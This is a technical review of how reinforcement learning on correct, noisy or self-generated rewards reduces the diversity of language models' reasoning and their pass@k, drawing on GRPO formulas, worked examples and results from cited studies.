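# Loss of reasoning diversity and pass@k when language models are trained by reinforcement learning on weak or self-generated rewards

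## Background: pass@k, group-based reinforcement learning, and rewards without labels

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and randomly draws one according to those probabilities. It can therefore solve a mathematics problem correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Reinforcement learning relies on this variation. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a reward score, and a training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

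Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on this procedure, which makes a model's first answer more likely to be right. But it often reduces the variety of the model's solutions, and the trained model may solve fewer problems than before when given a hundred attempts at each.

The simplest reward compares each answer with a known correct one. Correct answers cost money to collect, and for problems that human experts cannot solve there may be nobody to write them, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Since 2025 many researchers have therefore computed the reward from the model's own outputs, for instance from how often its answers agree. With such a reward, the loss of variety could plausibly happen sooner or be more severe, and nothing outside the model would correct an error that most of its answers share.

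### How a training step works

Much of the research on this effect uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a problem x, the model first samples a group of G complete solutions, y₁ to y_G, known as rollouts. A reward function gives each rollout a number rᵢ. The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout stands above or below its own group:

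Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Finally the parameters move in the direction

g = (1/G) Σᵢ Âᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability of the whole rollout under the model, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the answer.

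In practice, a step adds up these directions over many problems. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 16 rollouts for each of 512 problems. GRPO also has a clipping rule, which limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. The original version also penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. *DAPO* dropped that penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Many later experiments drop it too, so their objective has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

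Suppose that two of eight rollouts are correct and that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight rewards are identical, as when every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, each advantage is zero and the group does not change the model.

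Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, made this exact. For 0/1 rewards with m correct rollouts out of G, the update for one problem equals √(m(G−m))/G multiplied by the mean gradient direction of the correct rollouts minus that of the wrong ones. The multiplier is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the rollouts are all correct or all wrong. If the model solves the problem with probability p, the multiplier is zero with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. *DAPO* discards such groups and samples more problems until the batch is full.

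### pass@k and majority accuracy

The standard measure of what a model can do in several attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

A benchmark score averages this over problems. With k = 1 it reduces to ordinary single-attempt accuracy, pass@1.

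Nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. The obvious way is to put the observed success rate into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased answer. Their estimator draws n ≥ k samples, counts the c correct ones and computes

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sample subsets that contain no correct solution. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs miss the correct sample, so the estimate is 0.50. The obvious formula gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.44, and on average it errs in that direction, too low.

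Chen and colleagues also found that the best sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities, depends on k. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because higher temperatures produce more varied attempts and pass@k requires only one of them to be correct. When two models are compared at a single temperature, a difference in pass@k can therefore reflect how varied their samples are at that temperature as well as which problems they can solve.

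Using pass@k in practice requires a way to identify the correct attempt, such as a set of tests. Majority voting doesn't, because it selects the most common final answer among k samples. Majority accuracy, or maj@k, measures how often that answer is correct. As k grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. With large k, a problem with p = 0.3 is answered correctly if each wrong answer has a probability below 0.3, while one with p = 0.45 is answered incorrectly if a single wrong answer has probability 0.5. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of failure from one in which the correct answer is the most probable but loses the vote in a small sample.

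### An example with two problems

A benchmark of two problems shows how these measures can diverge. Before training, the model solves problem A 50% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before (p = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| B before (p = 0.02) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| **Average before** | **0.26** | **0.51** | **0.86** |
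| A after (p = 0.9) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B after (p = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average after** | **0.45** | **0.50** | **0.50** |

Single-attempt accuracy rises by nearly three quarters, while pass@64 falls from 0.86 to 0.50. The pass@k curves from before and after training cross by the fourth attempt. A was already certain to be solved within 64 attempts before training, so its large gain in success rate adds nothing to pass@64. B's success rate is in the range where pass@64 is most sensitive. Halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 would lower B's pass@64 from 0.73 to 0.47. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples would probably not change. If A's wrong answers are scattered, the vote gets A right before and after training, and it gets B wrong both times as long as some wrong answer is more common than the right one.

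With eight rollouts per group, fewer than 1% of the groups for A are unanimous at the start, compared with about 85% for B, nearly always because every rollout is wrong. Most steps therefore do nothing to reinforce B's rare correct solution, but B's probabilities still shift because all problems share the same parameters. In a real experiment, a measured zero for B may not be a true zero, since a success rate of one in a thousand yields no correct answer in 64 samples about 94% of the time.

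*DeepSeekMath* reported an early case in which reinforcement learning improved majority accuracy but not pass@k, using a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of mathematics problems. The paper concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Later experiments found that reinforcement learning lowered pass@k at large k.

### The rewards

GRPO works with any reward function, and the rest of the step stays the same when the reward changes. In the formulas below, a(y) is the final answer of rollout y, T is the rollout's length in tokens, p_t is the model's probability distribution over the next token at position t, y_t is the token the model sampled there, and V is the vocabulary size.

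| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Correct label | 1 if a(y) = a\*, otherwise 0, with a\* the known answer |
| Noisy label | the correct-label reward, with 0 and 1 exchanged with probability ε |
| Majority vote | 1 if a(y) = â, otherwise 0, with â the most common answer among the samples |
| Self-certainty | −log V − (1/(T·V)) Σ_t Σ_v log p_t(v) |
| Token entropy (negative) | (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v) |
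| Trajectory log-probability | (1/T) Σ_t log p_t(y_t) |

Training on the correct-label reward is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. For programs, a set of tests replaces the known answer. Some implementations give −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer, which makes no difference in GRPO because the advantage formula cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) models random error with the noisy-label formula. Under this model, a correct rollout earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε, a gap of 1 − 2ε. At ε = ½ the gap is zero, and each rollout has an even chance of being rewarded whether or not it is correct. Label errors in real datasets can be systematic instead. A wrong entry in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time it appears in a rollout for that problem, so drawing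 more rollouts does not average out the error.

Majority voting replaces the known answer a\* with a pseudo-label â, the model's most common answer, which the algorithm treats as correct. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in this form, to train directly on unlabelled test problems. It drew 64 samples per problem for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Unlike a\*, which is fixed, â comes from the current model and can change whenever the model does. When the same group of rollouts is used for both the vote and the rewards, the average reward is the share of rollouts that give the most common answer. It therefore measures agreement, and it rises to 1 when all rollouts converge on one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

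Majority vote also gives a training signal on problems where correct labels give none. In the first training batch that Wilson and colleagues examined, only 164 of 256 problems had both right and wrong rollouts, so correct labels could contribute nothing on the other 92, whereas majority vote often could. For example, a typical group for problem B has eight wrong answers, three of them the same. Correct labels produce no update from this group, but the majority-vote reward makes the repeated wrong answer more likely.

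The last three formulas are certainty rewards, which rise with the model's confidence in its own text and involve no vote. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) proposed training on self-certainty, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) from the uniform distribution to the model's next-token distribution. The token-entropy reward is the negative of the entropy −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. The trajectory reward is the log-probability of the text the model wrote, divided by its length. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that only the trajectory reward depends on which token the model drew, while the other two depend on the whole distribution at each position.

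Self-certainty and entropy can rank the same two distributions in opposite order. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03 in one case and 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 and 0.001 in the other. The first case is more certain by entropy (0.40 against 0.71, using natural logarithms), but the second is more certain by self-certainty (2.42 against 1.27), even though it is split almost evenly between two tokens. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it responds strongly to how close the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are to zero. Averaging over a rollout loses further information. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) points out that a response can score high overall while containing tokens of low certainty, and that the score does not check the reasoning.

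Certainty rewards also behave differently inside GRPO because they take continuous values. Two rollouts almost never get the same reward, so almost every group produces an update. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales even trivial differences in confidence to the same size as large ones. A group of eight correct solutions would produce no update under correct labels or a vote, but a certainty reward still pushes the model towards the solution it wrote most confidently.

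Majority vote and the certainty rewards are self-generated because they require only the model's own outputs. Researchers also call them intrinsic, label-free or unsupervised. He et al. distinguish them from rewards that need no human labels but still depend on something external, such as a compiler or a proof checker. Weak reward is a wider term for anything less reliable than a correct label, including noisy labels, purely random rewards and self-generated rewards.

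### What "diversity" can mean

Solutions can vary in their final answers, in the method that leads to an answer, or only in wording. Training can reduce one kind of variation and leave another intact, and no commonly used measure captures all three.

On problems with one correct answer, pass@k depends on the variety of final answers, and only insofar as they include the correct one. One correct sample is enough, so if a model solved a problem by algebra, geometry and brute enumeration before training and solves it by algebra alone afterwards, pass@k will not fall. When there are few possible answers, varied guesses can produce a high pass@k without any ability to solve the problem. GPQA-Diamond, for example, is a set of hard science questions with four options each. A model guessing at random would reach a pass@16 of 99% on it, well above the 85.6% that Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured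 in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base before any reinforcement learning.

When a problem has several valid answers, a setting that *MS-TTRL* (2026) studies, variety in the final answers is valuable in itself. A majority-vote reward works poorly here because it gives 0 to every valid answer except the most common one. A suitable measure is solution coverage, the share of all valid solutions that appear in a fixed number of samples.

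Variety of method is harder to measure because someone has to decide when two solutions count as the same. Jin and colleagues observe, for example, that two programs can look quite different but do exactly the same thing. Zhou and colleagues use an embedding model to convert each chain of reasoning into a vector and compare the vectors. This is automatic and takes little compute, but the result depends on which chains the embedding model maps to similar vectors.

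Researchers most often plot entropy, because the training software computes it anyway. Its relation to the three kinds of variety is exact in principle. The final answer and the method are both determined by the text, so the entropy of the whole response splits into a sum:

H(response) = H(answer) + H(method, given the answer) + H(wording, given both)

In practice, the last term can be much larger than the others. A free choice between two equally likely methods adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the total entropy of a solution. Papers usually report average entropy per token, and in a 1,000-token solution this choice adds only 0.0007 to that average. Fifty places where the model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus" add fifty times as much. Entropy can therefore fall a lot without any change in the methods, and losing a method may barely lower it. Entropy can also fall for reasons unrelated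 to the choice of solution. He and colleagues found that models trained on entropy-based rewards padded their responses with repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. A rapid drop in entropy is a more reliable sign of lost diversity. When entropy dropped quickly in the early *DAPO* runs, the responses within some groups were almost identical.

### Narrowing and collapse

Papers use the word "collapse" for both a fall in variety and a fall in accuracy, which are different events. Narrowing is a loss of variety in answers or methods, whatever happens to accuracy. Collapse, in the stricter sense, is a lasting fall in true accuracy after an early rise.

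Zhou and colleagues report a clear case of narrowing without a loss of accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes on a standard set of mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 problems. Pass@1, the usual measure of single-attempt accuracy, rose from 67.4% to 75.4%, while pass@16 fell from 89.6% to 86.9%. They call the underlying process "selection-induced diversity collapse", even though accuracy improved. *DAPO* similarly uses "entropy collapse" for a rapid fall in entropy, which does not by itself show whether accuracy has changed.

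He and colleagues trained a smaller model of the same family, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 problems, once with correct labels and once with majority votes. On three sets of competition problems, the vote-trained model at first matched or beat the label-trained one. Then its accuracy declined while its majority-vote reward kept rising, because the rollouts increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Detecting the decline required problems with known answers, since the reward measured only agreement.

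## What training on correct labels already does to the range of solutions

Reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's solutions even when every reward is correct. When training uses majority voting or noisy labels, only the loss of variety beyond that seen with correct labels can therefore be attributed to those rewards. Most measurements of the loss with correct labels use pass@k on mathematics problems.

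### Pass@k before and after training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models that other groups had trained on checkable answers with their starting models, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Later studies build on this comparison. In mathematics, the starting models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. GRPO training had used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Smaller experiments covered programming and problems with images. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

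The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but as k grew into the tens or hundreds, the starting models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard school competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model could solve 23 and its trained version 19, all of which the base model could also solve. Programming results were similar. In a block of problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, but one of those 20 was a problem the starting model had missed.

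A model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and it is more likely to do so at least once over many attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. On GSM8K, the counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model, so lucky guesses cannot explain much of the base model's lead.

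They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others, which shows when the loss occurs. All results are percentages.

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
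| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In this run, the first 150 steps raised single-attempt accuracy on new problems by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by only 3 more points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4, or about 36 of the 821 problems, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. When the step-150 GRPO model was compared with models trained by five other algorithms, three of those five still matched the base model's pass@256 on new problems.

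Yue and colleagues tested whether less random sampling explained the lower pass@k by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced randomness accounts for only part of the gap. Drawing 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 during training also helped a little. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

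### Counting every valid solution

Pass@k does not show how many ways a model can solve a problem, so Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, counted them directly. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for instance, the player can write 4×7+5−9 or 4×9−7−5. A program can list every valid expression, treating reorderings of a sum or product as the same solution, so solution coverage can be measured exactly, here over 320 samples per problem. A second program, written independently, produced identical lists for 500 test problems.

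Zhou and Li followed two training runs. For the first, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the prediction of a second, learned network instead of with the rewards of a group of rollouts. For the second, they tested published checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of training) of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which another developer had trained with GRPO. The PPO figures cover 150 problems outside the training data and the GRPO figures 135.

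| Run and step | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, untrained | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.633 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.570 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, single-attempt accuracy rose 5.6-fold, while pass@256 fell by about a third and solution coverage by two thirds. (Zhou and Li describe the accuracy gain as "more than fiftyfold", but their own table does not support that figure.) In the GRPO run, accuracy more than tripled and coverage fell by 43%.

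Zhou and Li measured the loss from step 50, when the model had begun to produce usable answers, because fewer than 3% of the untrained model's outputs followed the required format. The final PPO model still solves more problems in 256 attempts than the untrained one, so its losses are relative to a peak reached during training. However, the untrained model's low scores are a poor guide to how many solutions it could have found if it had followed the format.

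Coverage fell by about half, from 0.564 to 0.286, even on the 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275. The loss of harder problems therefore can't explain the whole fall in coverage. On the same 58 problems, pass@1 rose from 0.117 to 0.737 and pass@64 went from 0.960 to 0.971, so pass@64 alone would not have revealed the loss.

Another 33 problems were solvable at step 50 but not at step 275, and none were solvable only at step 275. Zhou and Li drew up to 2,048 samples from the step-275 model for each of the 33 and found no correct answer. However, in the original 320 samples, that model never answered these problems in a readable format. The 33 failures therefore reflect both formatting problems and failures to find a solution, so the 58 problems solvable at both steps are better evidence of narrowing.

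### Losing the first step

A model can miss a valid solution because it never starts on it, or because it starts and then makes a mistake. Zhou and Li call the two parts access and execution. They grouped solutions into families by the first number and the first operation. Both solutions to the 24 puzzle above begin with "4×", while others open with "7×" or "9−". For a family b,

P(solve through b) = P(begin with b) × P(finish correctly, given b)

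They first measured which factor had changed by comparing the probabilities that an early and a late checkpoint assigned to the same valid solutions. In the PPO run, tokens before the first operator lost an average of 4.50 nats of log-probability, making each about 90 times less likely. Later tokens lost only 0.28 nats each, a factor of 1.3. The GRPO run showed a similar imbalance, with average losses of 8.08 nats before the first operator and 0.71 after it. Because more tokens come after the first operator than before it, the opening's share of the lost log-probability over the whole solution was smaller than these per-token averages suggest, at roughly three quarters in the PPO run.

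Zhou and Li then tested execution by supplying an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and counting how often the model went on to a valid solution in that family. At step 275 of the PPO run, the rate was 0.018 without the opening and 0.212 with it. In the GRPO run, the opening raised the rate from 0.104 to 0.188.

Some of this increase is automatic, because a model that chooses freely will spend many of its attempts in other families. Giving an earlier checkpoint the same first steps removes this effect from the comparison. The PPO model then finished correctly at a rate of 0.113 at step 50 and 0.212 at step 275, so it became better at completing solutions that it had become less likely to begin. The clearest cases are 28 families that it used at step 50 but not once in 320 samples at step 275. When given the first step, it completed 48% of its attempts in these families at step 50 and 53%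 at step 275.

Some abandoned families are harder to recover. In a wider set of 276 unused families from other problems, supplying the first step led to a valid solution only 9% of the time. In the late GRPO model, supplying a first step also lowered the share of attempts that reached any valid solution from 43% to 35%, presumably because it steered the model away from the openings it handled best.

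Restoring part of an earlier checkpoint might bring back some solutions that the late model no longer begins, if it can still execute them. Zhou and Li replaced the parameters in layers 20 to 28 of the step-275 model with the average of their step-50 and step-275 values. On 100 problems with 64 samples each, coverage rose from 0.111 to 0.152. Pass@1 went from 0.278 to 0.305, a difference within sampling error, so the change did not visibly reduce accuracy. Taking half of the samples from each checkpoint raised coverage further, to 0.211, but cut pass@1 to 0.161.

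Changing the prompt or the sampling had less effect. Asking the model for a different method gave a coverage of 0.125, and raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 gave 0.127. A broader search over sampling settings, this time with 320 samples per problem, gave a best coverage of 0.194, far below the 0.337 at step 50. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that extra randomness recovers only part of what training removes.

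### Mathematics benchmarks

Nobody can list all the valid solutions to an ordinary mathematics problem, so researchers use proxies to measure the diversity of a model's solutions. Zhou and Li recorded the first complete calculation in each solution and computed the entropy of those calculations across 64 samples. They tested 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models from the same published GRPO series that Yue and colleagues used, and averaged the results over six benchmarks.

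| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 0.379 | 0.754 | 1.063 |
| 7B, after | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.744 |
| 14B, before | 0.377 | 0.774 | 1.207 |
| 14B, after | 0.546 | 0.774 | 0.711 |

Pass@64 barely changed, while the entropy of the opening calculation fell by 30% in the smaller model and 41% in the larger one. With 256 samples, the 7-billion-parameter base model slightly outperformed the trained model, solving all 200 GSM8K problems against 195, and 193 of 200 MATH-500 problems against 190. The average number of different first calculations per GSM8K problem fell much more sharply, from 9.0 to 2.2.

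One GSM8K problem illustrates the change. A baker makes 15 more cookies than planned, drops 5 and is left with 110. The baker had planned to bake twice as many as last year, and the problem asks how many cookies were baked last year. One can work backwards from 110 or write an equation for the unknown number. The base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After GRPO, the model never worked backwards in 64 attempts, and 53 of its solutions used the equation.

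Smaller models lose variety too. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) trained Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO on 7,500 MATH problems. They drew eight solutions per problem on six benchmarks and measured equation, lexical and embedding diversity. Equation diversity is the share of equations in a problem's solutions that are distinct. Lexical diversity measures the variety of short word sequences, and embedding diversity is the average distance between the solutions' embedding vectors.

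| Measure | 0.5B, before | 0.5B, after | 1.5B, before | 1.5B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation diversity | 0.5128 | 0.4418 | 0.4824 | 0.4014 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.4802 | 0.3880 | 0.4835 | 0.3836 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.0804 | 0.0574 | 0.0757 | 0.0549 |
| pass@1 (%) | 20.9 | 24.8 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
| pass@8 (%) | 44.2 | 45.4 | 59.9 | 60.2 |

All three measures fell in both models, by between 14% and 29%, while average pass@8 rose slightly. Wrong answers tend to vary, so a model that makes fewer mistakes could look less diverse without having lost any useful method. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct solutions only. Every measure still fell, on every benchmark and for both models. On GSM8K, the equation diversity of the smaller model's correct solutions fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The problems compared aren't exactly the same, since each model is measured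 only on those it solved at least twice, but this is unlikely to explain a drop that appears on every benchmark.

The same experiments show that a higher diversity score does not guarantee a higher pass@8. A competing method that rewards entropy in correct solutions raised the smaller model's equation diversity to 0.9871, but its pass@8 fell to 18.9%. Li and colleagues' method, which brings back stored solutions from the base model when training has made them less likely, kept equation diversity at 0.4840 with a pass@8 of 46.9%.

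Small falls in pass@k need more careful interpretation than falls in these diversity measures. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that 200 steps of reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the base model solved 20 and the trained model 19. A model with a 1-in-64 chance of solving a problem will fail all 64 attempts 36% of the time, so the number solved could easily drop by one without any change in the model. Verma acknowledges that 30 problems are too few for a tight estimate. The result is in the same direction as Yue and colleagues' curves but adds very little support for them.

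### Training that keeps more of the range

Some training improves reasoning without this effect. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Distillation is a form of supervised fine-tuning (learning to reproduce example solutions) in which the stronger model writes the examples. The distilled model's pass@k stayed well above its base model's across the whole range of k.

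On Countdown, Zhou and Li could control how many solutions each training problem came with. They used one, two, four or eight, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model the GRPO run had started from.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution per problem | 0.120 | 0.856 | 0.471 |
| Two | 0.221 | 0.893 | 0.551 |
| Four | 0.333 | 0.916 | 0.709 |
| Eight | 0.293 | 0.903 | 0.766 |
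| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Fine-tuning on even a single example solution per problem left the model with more coverage than GRPO did. However, none of the fine-tuned models matched GRPO's single-attempt accuracy, so the comparison does not show that a model can reach the same accuracy without narrowing. The approach also depends on a program that supplies many correct solutions, which most subjects lack. When Zhou and Li trained the four-solution model with GRPO for another 500 steps, its solutions became concentrated again despite the broad starting point, and the entropy of its rollouts fell to an average of 0.085 nats over the last 100 steps.

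Training in stages has given more encouraging results on ordinary mathematics. Olmo 3, an openly published model family, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers), and finally reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Zhou and Li found that the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 was 0.447 after fine-tuning, 0.508 after DPO and 0.613 after reinforcement learning. Its pass@64 went from 0.781 to 0.784 and then 0.828. The entropy of its first calculations ended at 1.137, close to the 1.189 it had after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also raised the pass@1 of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, with almost no change in its pass@64 or in this entropy.

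These figures begin after supervised fine-tuning, so they leave out any diversity lost during that stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traced Olmo 3 from its base model onwards, using embedding distance to compare 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization and creative writing as well as mathematics. In the line of models built for long reasoning, supervised fine-tuning on solutions from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and later reinforcement learning restored about 4 points. In the general-purpose line, whose examples came from more varied sources, supervised fine-tuning removed 38%, DPO another 23 points and reinforcement learning another 5. Models that received reinforcement learning directly on the base model kept 93% of its diversity.

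Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning text before measuring diversity, so their figures describe the final responses and cannot show whether the model still reaches them by different routes. The apparent reversal of the Countdown result, with supervised fine-tuning as the main cause of narrowing and reinforcement learning nearly harmless, may therefore not extend to reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning alone had also changed little in accuracy on at least one relevant task. They correctly answered between 49% and 61% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, against 56% for the base model, so their high diversity may partly reflect how little the training had altered them. On the same problems, the reinforcement-learning stage of the general-purpose line removed 37% of the base model's diversity, the largest loss in the study at any single stage other than supervised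 fine-tuning.

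## Why rewarding correct answers concentrates probability on few solutions

When labels are correct, every correct rollout earns the same reward, so the reward itself does not favour one valid solution over another. Probability concentrates on a few solutions because the algorithm samples rollouts from the model, so it most often reinforces the correct solutions that the model already writes most often.

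### An objective without a preference

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states as a theorem that the expected reward does not depend on how a model divides probability among correct solutions. Training maximizes the total probability of correct solutions, which is at its maximum of 1 for any model that never makes a mistake. A model that always writes the same correct solution therefore scores the same as one that divides its probability evenly among a hundred correct solutions.

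Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model gives the objective a preference, and it is for keeping the existing variety. The best possible model then satisfies

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model, R is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor. As Li and colleagues point out, training should therefore leave the ratios between correct solutions alone. If the starting model writes one of them four times as often as another, the ideal trained model does too.

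Real training departs from this ideal because the algorithm can identify a correct solution only by sampling it. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified case in which the reward covers only the correct solutions found in a finite sample from the base model. A correct solution missing from the sample counts as wrong, and rare solutions are more likely to be missing. They call this selection bias. They also prove that when the sample includes every correct solution, each one gains probability in proportion to what it already had, which they count as a second cause of narrowing. But proportional gains leave the ratios between correct solutions unchanged, so in this simplified case only selection bias can make a rare correct solution rarer relative to a common one.

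### The feedback loop

GRPO samples again at every step, from the model that the previous step produced, so an early imbalance can feed on itself. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give an equation for the drift. Suppose that each outcome i has its own adjustable score, that a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_i, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Then

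d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. For two correct outcomes, both advantages equal 1 − P, where P is the model's total probability of answering correctly. The equation becomes

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = (1 − P)(p_i − p_j)

The right-hand side is positive whenever i is more common than j. The more common solution appears in more rollouts, so it contributes more to the update. The update widens its lead, so it appears in even more rollouts at the next step.

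Take a model that writes a common correct solution 20% of the time, a rare correct one 5% of the time and a single wrong answer the remaining 75%. Solving the equations numerically gives this path:

| Total success rate | Common solution | Rare solution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (start) | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| 54% | 47% | 7% | 7 |
| 80% | 73% | 7% | 11 |
| 90% | 85% | 5% | 16 |
| 98% | 96% | 3% | 38 |

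The rare solution's probability rises at first, because both correct solutions take probability from the wrong answer. It then falls, although the rare solution earns the full reward every time it appears. If the model reached 90% success and kept the original four-to-one ratio of common to rare solutions, it would write the rare one 18% of the time.

The factor 1 − P slows the loop as the model makes fewer mistakes. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the model inevitably collapses onto one outcome, exponentially fast, even when rewards are equal. But for equally correct solutions, their equation implies only a drift that weakens as accuracy approaches 100%.

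With small groups of rollouts, this feedback loop can start even when all correct outputs are equally likely. Lochab and colleagues ran GRPO on a toy model with three correct outputs, small enough to track every probability exactly. When one correct output started with a higher probability, it came to dominate. When all outputs started equal, chance differences in the samples favored one correct output, and training amplified its lead. Sinha and colleagues found a similar result on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, where GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus.

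A solution that has become rare is unlikely to recover. At a probability of 0.1%, it appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts. In the other groups it gets no reinforcement, and it loses probability whenever an update makes an alternative more likely.

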